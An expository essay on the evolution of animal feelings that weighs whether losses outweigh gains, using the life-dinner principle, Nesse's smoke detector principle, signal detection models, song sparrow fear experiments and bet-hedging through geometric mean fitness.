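*Judgement-bias tests* rely on the tendency of people in a bad mood to expect the worst. Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004) trained rats to press a lever after one tone to get food, and to leave it alone after another tone to avoid a burst of noise. They then played tones in between. Rats that lived in unpredictable housing pressed more slowly and less often after tones close to the food tone, as if they were more pessimistic.

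Researchers can also measure stress hormones such as cortisol in an animal's blood or droppings. This is practical with wild animals, but these hormones help release energy for action, and their levels rise during exercise and mating as well as fear.

None of these measures shows where the neutral point between good and bad feelings is. A hen that prefers one cage to another may like both or hate both, and a pessimistic rat may still feel fairly good. The tests can show that one condition is better than another, but not whether an animal's good experiences outweigh its bad ones.

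Animals that behave normally may still be in pain. Predators pick out injured prey, so prey animals have evolved ways to avoid looking hurt. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2020), Jason Schukraft points out that they could have evolved either to hide their pain or to feel less of it. Schukraft suggests comparing how they react to pain with and without a predator nearby. If they react the same way in both cases, they probably feel less pain.

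Schukraft mainly asks whether species differ in their *intensity range*, the distance between their worst and best experiences. A honey bee's worst pain might be like a stubbed toe and its greatest pleasure like eating a decent banana, or both might exceed anything a human feels. Schukraft doubts that any species has only extremely faint feelings, because such feelings would motivate it poorly. One could reply that only the relative strength of feelings matters, so a bee whose feelings are all faint would still act on the strongest. Schukraft answers that strong motivation and strong feeling normally go together, and that anyone who thinks insects have the first without the second needs to explain how the two became separated. The evidence from rats on amphetamines weakens this answer a little, at least for pleasure.

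Schukraft thinks other mammals are more likely to have roughly the same range of intensity as humans than a much narrower one, but finds no good way to measure intensity across species. Researchers know far more about animals' pain than about their happiness, because the science of animal welfare grew out of efforts to reduce suffering.

### The dispute over wild lives

The argument that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy is based partly on how many die young. A tuna can lay ten million eggs, yet in a stable population only about two of a pair's offspring live to replace them. Tomasik and the philosopher Oscar Horta argue that most animals therefore die soon after birth, often painfully, with too little pleasure beforehand to make up for it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also says in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (2025) that most wild animals have quite bad lives.

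The estimate compares how long fish spend dying as larvae with how long they live as adults. For each adult that breeds, it assumes 10,000 young larvae that take ten minutes each to die and 1,000 older larvae that take a day each. It then multiplies these times by the chance that the fish are conscious:

| Stage | Total time | Chance of being conscious | Weighted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult's life | 365 days | 75% | 274 days |
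| Deaths of 1,000 older larvae | 1,000 days | 50% | 500 days |
| Deaths of 10,000 young larvae | 69 days | 10% | 7 days |

On these figures, fish spend nearly twice as long dying young as living as adults. But almost all of the time spent dying comes from assuming that the older larvae take a day to die, as they might if they starved. If predators swallowed all the larvae within ten seconds, the weighted time spent dying would fall from 507 days to about four hours. The chances of consciousness used in these figures are also guesses.

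The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2023) are more optimistic. They argue that most deaths are short compared with the life before them, and that shock may numb the pain of being eaten. An animal that lives near predators is not necessarily in constant fear. Wild animals also have many pleasures, some of which come with bad experiences, as when a hungry animal eats. These are good reasons to doubt that an adult gazelle's life is mostly suffering, but they are weaker for a larva that starves within days of hatching, since it hardly lives before it dies.

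Another philosopher, Michael Plant, doubts that anyone can know the balance of good and bad experiences. He imagines a zebra that lives for 25 years, sleeps eight hours a day and takes six minutes to die in a lion's jaws. For its death to cancel out an otherwise pleasant life, each minute of dying would have to be about 1.5 million times as bad as an average waking minute was good, which Plant finds hard to believe. Bentham's Bulldog replies that extreme suffering can be tens of thousands of times as intense as mild suffering. That would still be too little for Plant's zebra, but it could be enough for an animal that lives only a few weeks.

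Plant's deeper objection is that nobody can check such guesses. Two people who disagree about which of two oddly shaped containers holds more water can weigh them and learn to guess better, but they have no similar way to test whether a zebra's life is good or bad overall. This objection applies equally to confident optimism and confident pessimism. It is a problem even for farm animals, which are much easier to observe. Rethink Priorities' *Valuing Impacts Across Species* (2024) still treats it as uncertain whether their lives are bad overall. Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by calculating the balance of good and bad experiences from how often animals fail to reproduce, but their models also rely on uncertain assumptions.

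For now, evolutionary explanations are easier to test on people. Shriver describes a study in which Larsen had people record their feelings for 56 days, while raters judged how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. On days when the good and bad events were about equal, people reported more negative feeling than positive. But the sampling studies show that mildly good states are more common in ordinary life. An explanation has to account for both findings. Most people don't feel bad when nothing is happening, as they would if evolution had made bad experiences stronger simply by shifting every feeling downwards.

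## Why one fatal error costs more than one missed gain

Carl Shulman suggested in a 2012 essay that for humans, the pleasure of an orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury, because dying costs far more reproductive success than one act of sex adds. The writer Magnus Vinding discusses this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

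1. Death removes all the offspring that an animal could still expect to have.
2. One meal or mating usually adds only a small fraction of that number.
3. The more a response changes an animal's expected number of offspring, the more strongly natural selection acts on it.
4. Animals should therefore avoid likely causes of death more strongly than they pursue any single meal or mating.

An individual's *remaining reproductive value* is the number of offspring it can still expect to have. A gazelle that has had ten young and can expect three more has a remaining reproductive value of three, because dying now would not undo the ten births. Its death might mean the loss of more than three offspring if some of its young still depend on it. Few other events can reduce an animal's reproductive success as much, though an injury that leaves it unable to breed comes close.

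There is a *loss asymmetry* when the worst single event lowers fitness by more than the best single event raises it. This depends on the size of the gains as well as on how much death lowers fitness.

### How many meals a life is worth

Suppose an animal expects 3 more offspring and each meal adds 0.02 to that number. Death then loses as many expected offspring as 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 meals would add. If a meal carries a probability *p* of death, the expected loss is 3*p* offspring, so the meal is worth eating only when 3*p* is less than 0.02, or *p* is below about 0.67%. An animal that accepted a 1% risk would lose 0.03 expected offspring to gain 0.02.

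An old animal that expects only 0.1 more offspring loses just 5 meals' worth by dying. It should accept a risk of up to 20%, or about 17% if a meal does nothing for an animal that dies while eating it. (For the younger animal, this correction hardly matters.)

| Animal | Expected future offspring | Value of the meal | Cost of death in meals | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its prime | 3 | 0.02 | 150 | 0.67% |
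| Old | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 20% |
| In its prime but starving | 3 | 0.32 | about 9 | about 11% |
| Old, and gaining less from food | 0.1 | 0.00067 | 150 | 0.67% |

The starving animal has a 10% chance of dying if it misses this meal, so eating saves 0.3 expected offspring on top of the usual gain of 0.02. Whether missing the meal counts as a missed gain or as a loss depends on the baseline.

The last row drops the assumption that food helps the old animal as much as the young one. If a meal instead raises each animal's future breeding by the same percentage, it adds little for an animal with little breeding left. The old animal should then be exactly as cautious as the young one.

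### The rabbit and the fox

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs applied similar reasoning to predators and prey. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, but a fox that loses one only goes hungry. All else being equal, they expected this to put rabbits under stronger selection and keep them ahead of foxes. They called this the *life-dinner principle*.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, agree that the prey has more to lose in a single chase, but show that selection on the prey is not necessarily stronger. Selection also depends on how often each animal is in a chase, and because prey usually outnumber their predators, each prey animal is in fewer chases than each predator.

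This invented example uses their first model, in which fitness is proportional to lifespan. Each fox makes 100 attacks a year, and 30 succeed. There are 100 rabbits per fox, so each rabbit faces one attack a year. Other causes kill both species at a rate of 0.2 a year. Hunger kills foxes at an additional rate of 0.1 a year, which falls as they catch more rabbits. A rabbit whose chance of dying in an attack fell from 30% to 29% would live about 2% longer. A fox whose success rate rose from 30% to 31% would live about 1.1% longer, so selection is stronger on the rabbits.

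With 1,000 rabbits per fox, each rabbit faces an attack only once in ten years. The same improvement now lengthens its life by just 0.4%, and selection is stronger on the foxes, even though a rabbit that loses a chase still dies. In general, selection is stronger on the prey when

*b* < (kills per predator)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (predators' deaths from other causes ÷ prey's deaths from other causes),

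where *b* measures how easily predators starve and both kinds of death are yearly rates. In the example *b* is 3, and the right-hand side falls from 9 to 0.9 as rabbits become more common.

Dawkins proposed the *rare-enemy principle* soon after the life-dinner principle. It holds that rare predators have a weak effect on common prey. McLean and colleagues also cite research on food webs in which traits for catching food typically evolved much faster than traits for avoiding capture.

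A danger can be fatal and still be too rare to produce much of a defence, which is a problem for the third step of the argument. It is a smaller problem for pain and fear than for running speed, because the same capacity for pain helps protect an animal from fire, falls, infected wounds and rivals. Each of these dangers may be rare, but together they could put pain under strong selection.

### Whether animals with less to lose take more risks

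If animals weigh danger against what they have to lose, those with less remaining reproductive value should be bolder. Colin Clark set out this idea in 1994 as the *asset-protection principle*, in which the asset is remaining reproductive value. Reinhardt (2002) writes in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* that, under Clark's model, animals should become more cautious as they build up assets, but generally more willing to accept danger late in the feeding season.

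The largest body of evidence comes from experiments on hunger. *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours* (Moran, Sánchez-Tojar and colleagues, 2020) combined 126 studies in which researchers varied animals' diets and then tested how the animals reacted to predators or unfamiliar things. Poorly fed animals took about 26% more risk on average, and the difference was largest when they had to feed near a predator. This average may be too high, because the increase was about 10%, and not clearly distinguishable from zero, in studies whose results Moran and colleagues could get only by writing to the researchers.

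Hungry animals may take risks because they have less to lose or because they need the food more. Diet experiments alone can't easily separate these explanations. Moran and colleagues also looked at whether hunger affected long-lived species differently, since these species usually have more future breeding to protect, but the results were ambiguous.

The sand knifefish, an Amazonian species, lives for about two years, breeds in a single season near the end of its life, and hides in the sand when moonlight would make it visible to predators. For *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, Poon and Crampton (2026) kept 23 adults and 21 juveniles under artificial moonlight and varied their food. On full-moon nights, adults in above-average condition were hardly active, while the thinnest, about a third below normal weight, were active for nearly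 an hour. On dark nights, an adult's condition made no detectable difference to how active it was.

Poon and Crampton found that thin adults were bolder than fat ones but thin juveniles were not, which suggests that hunger alone doesn't make fish bold. They had expected this difference because juveniles have a year or more to regain weight before they breed, while thin adults have little time left. The comparison isn't perfect, since the adults took about five months to become thin enough and the juveniles only two.

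Age and illness may also change how much an animal risks. Duffield and colleagues (2018) gave male crickets cues of infection and measured how much they called for mates. Young males called less, while old males called more when the cue was strongest, possibly because they had few chances left to mate.

Studies that try to measure remaining reproductive value directly have been less encouraging. Fisher, David and colleagues (2018), in *Lifespan and age, but not residual reproductive value or condition*, filmed wild field crickets in a Spanish meadow and repeatedly tested 137 of them by putting each in a tube and seeing whether it came out within half an hour. Crickets became more likely to come out as they aged, but their remaining reproductive value made no difference. Delaney, Hoekstra and Janzen (2021), in *Age Predicts Risky Investment Better Than Residual Reproductive Value*, got a similar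 result from 31 years of data on nesting painted turtles.

The cricket result is weaker evidence than it looks. Fisher and colleagues defined remaining reproductive value as the share of a cricket's lifetime matings still to come. That measure gives the same score to a cricket with one of its two matings left and one with ten of its twenty left, although the second could lose ten times as many matings. A cricket also cannot know how many matings it will have, so selection could only have made it respond to rough signs such as age, hunger or infection.

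The basic argument could be right even if animals never adjusted their caution to their own prospects. Selection might have given every member of a species the same strong aversion to danger, based on what an average member had to lose. The hunger experiments do show that this aversion is not absolute, because many animals will accept more danger to get food.

### When one victory is worth a lifetime

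Some gains are far larger than a meal. A winning entry in the *BMC Ecology image competition* shows two male southern elephant seals fighting over a harem of 127 females. According to *Inter‐ and intrasex habitat partitioning in the highly dimorphic southern elephant seal*, about 4% of males account for most of the matings. Winning a harem may raise a bull's reproductive success above the average by much more than an early death would lower it.

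Vinding replies that fathering many offspring takes continual effort, whereas death is a single event. A powerful male also has more to lose by dying, since death would prevent all his future matings.

The argument that one fatal error does more harm than one missed gain fits female elephant seals well. In a study of 7,735 northern females, the 6% who had ten or more pups produced 55% of all the pups (UC Santa Cruz, 2019). These mothers had so many because they bred every year and lived long, up to the age of 23. No single birth added much to a mother's total, but an early death would have prevented most of her births.

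One fight can greatly change how many offspring a male goes on to have. Suppose a bull has a 20% chance of winning a harem. If he wins, he can expect 50 more pups, and if he loses, he can expect 1. Before the fight, his remaining reproductive value is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8. Winning would raise it by 39.2, but dying would lower it by only 10.8. Losses therefore don't outweigh gains for this bull, since winning would change his reproductive value more than three times as much as dying would.

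The victory is worth so much partly because it is unlikely. His expected total of 10.8 pups already accounts for his chance of winning, so a small chance of a large rise has to balance a large chance of a smaller fall. For the same reason, an animal whose life normally goes well can lose more from a rare disaster than it can gain from one more success.

Once the bull has won, however, he has 50 expected pups to lose, more than the victory gained him. Vinding's reply is right about this, because when a success consists of better prospects, death can still take them all away. Males of other species also need to survive to benefit from winning. Male Steller sea lions hold their territories for four to eight years on average, according to *Age Specific Survival Rates of Steller Sea Lions at Rookeries*. In meerkats, lifetime breeding success depends both on whether an animal becomes dominant and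 on how long it stays dominant.

The reply is weaker when the benefits come quickly. In *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, Waples (2024) reports that the average reproductive output of male northern elephant seals peaks at ages 10 to 11 and then drops rapidly to zero. Waples leaves open how long a typical male keeps a harem. If a male keeps one for only a single season, he gets most of the benefit within weeks and loses little by dying the following year.

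Male northern elephant seals also take large risks to grow big enough to fight for females. Kienle, Friedlaender and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between foraging reward and mortality risk drive sex-specific foraging strategies*, tracked both sexes at sea and estimated that a male had a 45% chance of dying on a feeding trip, against 12% for a female. Males feed near the coast, where they gain energy about four times as fast as females but probably meet more sharks and killer whales. The estimate for males comes from only 39 animals, but the difference is large, and it suggests that selection can favour accepting a high risk of death when the possible reproductive gain is big enough.

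The argument that death outweighs a missed gain is strongest for animals that reproduce a little at a time, and weakest for males that compete for a few chances to father many offspring. If the strength of feelings matched the effect on reproduction, these males' pleasures or cravings should come closer in strength to their worst pains than females' do. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Avoiding death without suffering

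An animal can be very good at avoiding death without feeling anything. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010) point out that animals can protect themselves with spines, shells or toxins as well as by running away, and that they also feed less to stay safe. A tortoise's shell protects it from predators whether or not it is afraid. Defensive behaviour need not involve feeling either. A switch can stop an engine when its oil pressure falls, and even single-celled organisms use information about their surroundings to make useful decisions.

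In animals that do have feelings, the intensity of the worst feelings doesn't closely follow the risk of death. Carbon monoxide can kill people without pain, while kidney stones are agonising but seldom fatal. Carbon monoxide was probably too rare in the past for selection to produce a warning, which would fit the rare-enemy principle. But kidney stones show that extreme pain can occur when comparatively little fitness is at stake.

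Vinding also questions whether pleasure draws animals towards food and mates. Perhaps cravings drive them both to seek opportunities and to escape danger, and the craving to escape is stronger. Satisfying a craving might then bring only relief, as Schopenhauer thought. This would change what we should compare, but the imbalance would remain, because an overwhelming need to escape would presumably still feel very bad.

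A further difficulty is that feelings can lead an animal to the right choices without being proportional to the stakes. In the example of the meals, the loss from death is 150 times the gain from a meal, but fear only has to be stronger than hunger when the risk of death is above 0.67% and weaker when it is below that. An animal that faces many different risks and rewards needs feelings of many different strengths, but their range could be compressed. If each tenfold increase in the stakes made a feeling one step stronger, certain death would feel only about two steps worse than missing a meal, and the animal could still make all the same choices.

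## False alarms and the regulation of fear and pain

The animals in the last section's examples knew how dangerous each meal was, but real animals have to judge danger from sights, sounds and smells that often don't indicate any. *Signal detection theory*, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, is a method for working out the best way to act on such uncertain cues.

Suppose an impala hears a rustle behind a bush and can either run or keep grazing. Running from a harmless rustle is a *false alarm*, which wastes some energy and grazing time. Ignoring a lion is a *miss*, which may be fatal. Lions tend to rustle more loudly than birds, but some birds are louder than some lions, so the impala cannot avoid both errors. It can only run when a rustle is louder than some threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms.

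The impala should run when

Running from a sound that might be a lion is worthwhile on average when (chance that a lion would make this sound ÷ chance that something harmless would) > (odds against a lion before hearing the sound) × (loss from a false alarm ÷ loss that running prevents if there is a lion).

For example, suppose lions make 1 in 100 rustles, so the odds against a lion are 99 to 1, and running from a lion prevents a loss 1,000 times as great as the loss from a false alarm. The right-hand side is then about 0.1. The impala should run even if a harmless animal is five times as likely as a lion to make that sound (a left-hand side of 0.2), but not if it is twenty times as likely (0.05).

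### The smoke detector principle

Nesse (2005), in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, derives a simpler rule. Running costs the impala an amount *C* whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs it a larger amount *H* if there is a lion and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance of a lion, given the sound, then staying costs *p* × *H* on average. The impala should therefore run whenever

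*C* < *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

Nesse supposes that running uses 300 kilocalories and that an attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. The impala should then run whenever the chance of a lion is above one in 1,000. If it ran from 1,000 noises at this threshold, 999 of them would be harmless on average. The rule assumes that running prevents all the harm. If running prevented only half of it, *H* would be half as large and the threshold would double to one in 500.

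Nesse calls this the *smoke detector principle*, because people accept a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast so that it won't miss a real fire. The principle applies to pain, fever, vomiting and coughing as well as fear. A defence can be working properly even if most of the suffering it causes is unnecessary. This would also explain why doctors can usually relieve pain or fever safely. Blocking a defence is sometimes harmful, as when codeine suppresses a cough that was clearing the lungs and the patient gets pneumonia.

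The figure of 999 in 1,000 applies only to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms. Nesse works through several cases in which harmless and dangerous cues each follow a bell curve. The separation between the curves is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Harm ÷ cost of defence | Cues that come from danger | Separation | Harmless cues that cause alarm | Dangers missed | Alarms that are false |
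|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 58% | 1.4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 99% | 0.0004% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 91% | 0.04% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 21% | 0.07% | 65% |

In the second row the animal runs from almost everything, yet only half its alarms are false, because half the cues come from real danger. False alarms greatly outnumber real ones only when danger is fairly rare.

In the last row, the animal is better at telling the cues apart, and its rate of reacting to harmless cues falls from 91% to 21%. Nesse writes that the improvement helps only a little and leaves this rate unchanged. That seems to be a slip, because Nesse's own formula gives 21%, and the figure of 65% would be wrong without it. An animal with sharp senses can therefore be very safe without being alarmed most of the time.

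Nesse could not find measurements of these curves for any real defence. The principle shows that a well-adjusted defence can produce many false alarms, but not that any particular animal or person has the right number.

Experience also changes the threshold. People and animals usually become less afraid of something after meeting it many times without harm, and more easily frightened after an attack. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may develop when people react to a panic attack as if it had been a real danger, which lowers their threshold and makes another attack more likely.

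In *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders*, Patten (2018) simulated a similar problem, treating depression as a defence against severe events. Simulated people who adjusted their thresholds to the number of severe events generally coped well. But if four such events came in the first five years and none in the next five, the low threshold persisted and caused many false alarms. Patten illustrates each case with a single run, and whether depression is a defence is debatable. Still, the simulation shows how a useful way of learning about danger could leave someone anxious or miserable long after the danger had passed.

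### Errors in both directions

*Error management theory* applies the same reasoning to beliefs and judgements. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced it in 2000 to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. They argued that for men in the evolutionary past, missing a real opportunity to mate was a worse mistake than pursuing someone who was not interested.

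Haselton and Daniel Nettle later extended the theory to three kinds of bias. The first protects people from harm, as when they learn to avoid a food that made them sick. The second affects how people interpret one another's intentions. The third affects how people see themselves and includes the tendency to overrate their own qualities and their control over events.

The theory therefore predicts that bad things count for more than good ones only in some situations. It predicts undue pessimism where missing a threat does more harm than a false alarm, and undue optimism where failing to try does more harm than trying and failing. For example, a bull elephant seal might leave more offspring if it overrated its chances of winning a harem.

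A bias in behaviour doesn't require a mistaken belief. The impala could correctly estimate a 1% chance of a lion and run anyway. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) suggest in *The evolution of error* that selection may still have favoured mistaken beliefs, because a brain that simply overestimates danger could be faster, or use less energy, than one that tracks probabilities and the harm each mistake would do.

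Johnson and colleagues also suggest that most, if not all, psychological biases fit the theory. This breadth makes the theory harder to test, because almost any bias, hopeful or fearful, would fit if the error it guards against had done more harm in the past than the opposite error. The theory therefore explains a bias only when there is independent evidence of how much harm each error did.

### When more danger makes boldness the better choice

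*The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that animals facing the same decision again and again should sometimes be less ready to run where predators are more common. Signal detection theory seems to imply that they should be more ready to run in such places.

In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy in each time step. If it forages, it finds two units and so gains one overall, but it dies if a predator is present. If it flees, it is safe but finds nothing, so it loses one. It starves if its reserves reach zero, and can breed once they reach ten. In each step it receives a cue that averages 0 when there is no predator and 2 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1.

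Trimmer and colleagues calculated which threshold for running away gave the animal the best chance of breeding. The best threshold rose as the chance of a predator in each step rose from 0.05 to 0.1 and then 0.2. In more dangerous places, the animal did best by ignoring some cues that it should run from in safer ones.

This happens because an animal that flees has to make up the lost energy later, and risks meeting predators while it does so. Fleeing therefore adds little later risk when predators are rare, but more when they are common.

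McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, get the same result from a simpler model without starvation. Let θ (theta) be the animal's chance of ever having one more unit of energy than it has now. If it forages and survives, it has that unit at once. If it flees, it drops back one and then has to gain two, which it manages with probability θ × θ. So

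θ = *b* + *a*θ²,

where *b* is the chance that it forages and survives, and *a* is the chance that it flees. The best threshold is the one that makes θ as large as possible.

The table compares the thresholds from this formula with those from the single-decision theory, which keeps the losses from errors fixed at their values for a danger of 0.1.

| Chance of a predator | Best threshold, single decision | Harmless cues it flees from | Best threshold, repeated decisions | Harmless cues it flees from |
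|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 16% | 0.54 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 27% | 0.61 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 42% | 0.76 | 22% |

When the chance of a predator is 0.05, an animal that flees needlessly still has a 98% chance of reaching the energy level it would have reached by foraging. When the chance of a predator is 0.2, the animal has only an 87% chance of reaching that level. A false alarm therefore does more than six times as much harm at the higher risk, which outweighs the greater likelihood that a given cue comes from a predator.

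The bolder animal still flees slightly more often overall (in 36% of steps, up from 33%), because it meets more real predators. But only half of its alarms are false, compared with 86% in the safer place.

The result changes if animals can also die from causes they cannot control, such as disease. Fleeing then has an extra disadvantage even where predators are rare, because it delays breeding and makes the animal more likely to die of disease first. Trimmer and colleagues find that the best threshold for fleeing becomes U-shaped. With very few predators, the animal should run only from strong cues. As predators become more common, it should at first become more cautious, as the standard theory predicts. Once they are very common, it should become bolder again, because constant fleeing would delay breeding too long.

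The standard prediction also holds if fleeing does not use up reserves, or if the danger will soon pass and the animal can eat later. *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory* (Biegler and Brandtzæg, 2024) shows that the best bias can also reverse when errors become more or less harmful during a single decision.

This is consistent with the smoke detector principle, since the animals in these models still run from many harmless cues, but it shows that how much an animal loses from a false alarm varies. It also makes behaviour a less reliable guide to how animals feel. An animal that startles at an ambiguous sound might be used to a safe home, and one that hardly reacts might be in constant danger. The judgement-bias tests described earlier could therefore mislead researchers.

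Some fish become less reactive when danger is constant. Brown and colleagues found that cichlids accustomed to high risk reacted less strongly to every concentration of a chemical alarm cue. Ferrari, Elvidge and colleagues (2010), in *The responses of prey fish to temporal variation in predation risk*, found that this was probably not because the fish had stopped noticing the cue. Minnows raised under constant high risk also return to normal shoaling sooner after a disturbance, according to *Paternal care effects outweigh gamete-mediated and personal environment effects*.

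Other experiments found the opposite. *Living in a risky world* describes fish and amphibian larvae that were exposed to the smell of injured members of their own species several times a day for four days. Afterwards, any unfamiliar smell frightened them, but not those kept in low-risk conditions. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, likewise found that living under a risk of predation made fish more anxious. Such wariness may be useful. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* mentions captive fish that survived better in the wild if they had been exposed to predator cues early in life.

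These results may be compatible with the model. Four days may be too short for a fish to learn that danger is permanent, and the model predicts caution when danger is likely to pass. Trimmer and colleagues cite a review that found that animals with more time to assess their situation were more likely to become bolder. A new smell also differs from a familiar one because the fish has no experience from which to judge how dangerous it is.

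### What fear costs songbirds

The smoke detector principle depends on false alarms doing little harm compared with misses. Zanette and colleagues (2011) measured the harm alarms do to wild song sparrows on small islands in British Columbia. They protected every nest with nets and electric fences, and used video cameras to confirm that predators took no eggs or chicks. Loudspeakers near some nests played the sounds of predators such as hawks, owls and raccoons every few minutes, day and night, in alternating four-day periods throughout the 130-day breeding season. Other nests got similar sounds from harmless animals, such as a goose's honk in place of a raven's caw.

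The 12 females that heard predators produced 40% fewer young than the 12 that did not. They laid fewer eggs, fewer of the eggs hatched, and more of the chicks died. The frightened birds built their nests in denser, thornier plants, left their eggs for longer at a time and brought their chicks less food.

Allen, Clinchy and Zanette (2022), in *Fear of predators in free-living wildlife reduces population growth over generations*, repeated the experiment over three years and 104 territories. Compared with the other birds, those that heard predators laid 10% fewer eggs, and the losses continued at every later stage:

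| Stage | Reduction compared with other birds |
|---|---|
| Eggs laid | 10% |
| Eggs surviving to hatch | 11% |
| Chicks surviving to leave the nest | 21% |
| Young surviving to the end of the season | 26% |
| **All stages combined** | **53%** |

The next year, the researchers found 15 young from the territories with predator sounds and 32 from the others. They estimate that the frightened population would shrink by 9% a year while the other grew by 6%. These growth rates are less certain than the fall in the number of young because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

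False alarms clearly harmed these sparrows, but a single one may have done very little harm. If the speakers played a predator sound every five minutes, they played nearly 19,000 in a season, and a 40% loss works out at about 0.002% of a year's young for each. Nesse's rule could therefore hold for each alarm even though the alarms together greatly reduced the number of young. A sparrow that treated every decision as its only one would ignore how its losses added up.

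Hearing predators did not significantly affect whether the adults survived. Allen and colleagues suggest that parents protect themselves in ways that harm their chicks, which makes sense if surviving parents can breed again. But the researchers use "fear" to mean defensive behaviour, so the experiments do not show how much the sparrows suffered.

### How strong an alarm has to be

Nesse's rule specifies when a defence should go off, not how bad it should feel. *C* is the fitness an animal loses by mounting the defence, so suffering adds to *C* only if it makes the animal less likely to survive or breed. If terror used no more energy and disrupted behaviour no more than mild unease, *C* would be the same for both.

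Nesse has a separate model for defences that vary in strength, such as fever and pain. A stronger defence prevents more harm but also does more harm itself, and each increase usually helps less than the one before. For example, pain twice as disabling would probably not protect an injured leg twice as well. The best level is the one at which a slight increase would do as much harm as it prevented.

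In one of Nesse's illustrations, a defence of strength *L* itself does 0.05 × *L* of harm, and the threat still does 1 ÷ (*L* + 0.1). The total harm is lowest, at about 0.44, when *L* is about 4.4. A defence three units weaker would raise the total by 0.31, but one three units stronger would raise it by only 0.06. An animal that cannot judge the right level exactly should therefore err towards too much pain. The reverse is true when too strong a defence is itself dangerous, as when a very high fever causes seizures.

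This gives some reason to expect pain to be stronger than necessary, but not to expect its strength to increase in proportion to the stakes. If the injury in this example were a hundred times as harmful, the best defence would be only about ten times as strong. The increase would be smaller still if the benefits of a stronger defence levelled off faster. Nesse chose these curves as illustrations, and their real shape for pain is unknown.

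False alarms may help explain why anxiety was the third most common emotion in the French phone study, even though few participants can have been in danger when they answered. They don't explain why the worst fear and pain are so intense, because frequent mild alarms would protect an animal just as well unless the animal ignored them or reacted too slowly.

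## Why a lineage is hurt more by bad years than helped by good ones

A song sparrow that raises three chicks in spring and three more in summer has six, so its successes add up within a season. But they multiply across generations, because the chicks have chicks of their own. This multiplication makes a *lineage* (a line of descendants that carry the same trait) more vulnerable to bad years than its average success suggests, which may be another reason losses matter more than gains.

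### How growth multiplies

Suppose 100 annual plants leave 1.5 offspring each in a good year, and those 150 offspring leave 0.5 offspring each in a bad year. The lineage now has 75 plants, a quarter fewer than it started with, even though the two growth rates, 1.5 and 0.5, average 1.

*Geometric mean fitness* is the steady growth rate that would have the same result. To find it, we multiply the growth rates of all *n* generations and take the *n*th root:

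*G* = (*R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The geometric mean here is √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 0.87, so the lineage shrinks on average by about 13% a generation. The ordinary average is called the *arithmetic mean*.

If any year's growth rate is zero, the product of all the rates is zero. A lineage that triples three years in a row and has no survivors in the fourth has an arithmetic mean growth rate of 2.25 and a geometric mean of zero. This is an *absorbing loss*, one from which the lineage cannot recover.

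For smaller ups and downs, Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, derive a common approximation. Let μ (mu) be the arithmetic mean and σ² (sigma squared) the variance, which is the average squared distance from μ. We can write each year's growth rate as μ(1 + *x*), where *x* is how far that year was above or below average, as a proportion. Multiplying growth rates is the same as adding their logarithms, and for small *x*

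ln[μ(1 + *x*)] ≈ ln μ + *x* − *x*²/2.

Over many years the *x* terms average out to zero, but the squares do not, because they are positive in good and bad years alike. Their average is σ²/μ². Turning the logarithms back into a growth rate gives

*G* ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ).

The geometric mean is therefore roughly the arithmetic mean minus half the variance divided by the mean. With growth rates of 1.1 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.995, which is correct to three decimal places. With 1.5 and 0.5, it gives 0.875, while the exact value is 0.866. The approximation becomes less accurate as the swings get larger.

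The imbalance between good and bad years also depends on whether we compare changes of equal amounts or equal proportions. A year that adds half an offspring per plant helps a lineage less than a year that removes half an offspring per plant hurts it. But a year that doubles the number of offspring exactly cancels a year that halves it.

### Bet-hedging

*Bet-hedging* means accepting lower average fitness in return for less variation between generations. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate it with Seger and Brockmann's 1987 example of a plant for which dry and wet years are equally likely. The figures are relative numbers of seeds, so a 1 could stand for 100 seeds.

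| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture of both specialists | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean but still replaces either specialist in the long run. This is *conservative bet-hedging*, in which every individual does tolerably well whatever happens. The plant in the last row does even better through *diversified bet-hedging*, producing 44% dry-year specialists and 56% wet-year specialists. Each offspring's success varies as much as any other specialist's, but the offspring don't all fail in the same year. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two strategies as ends of a continuum, since a trait can reduce both the risk to each individual and the similarity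 between individuals.

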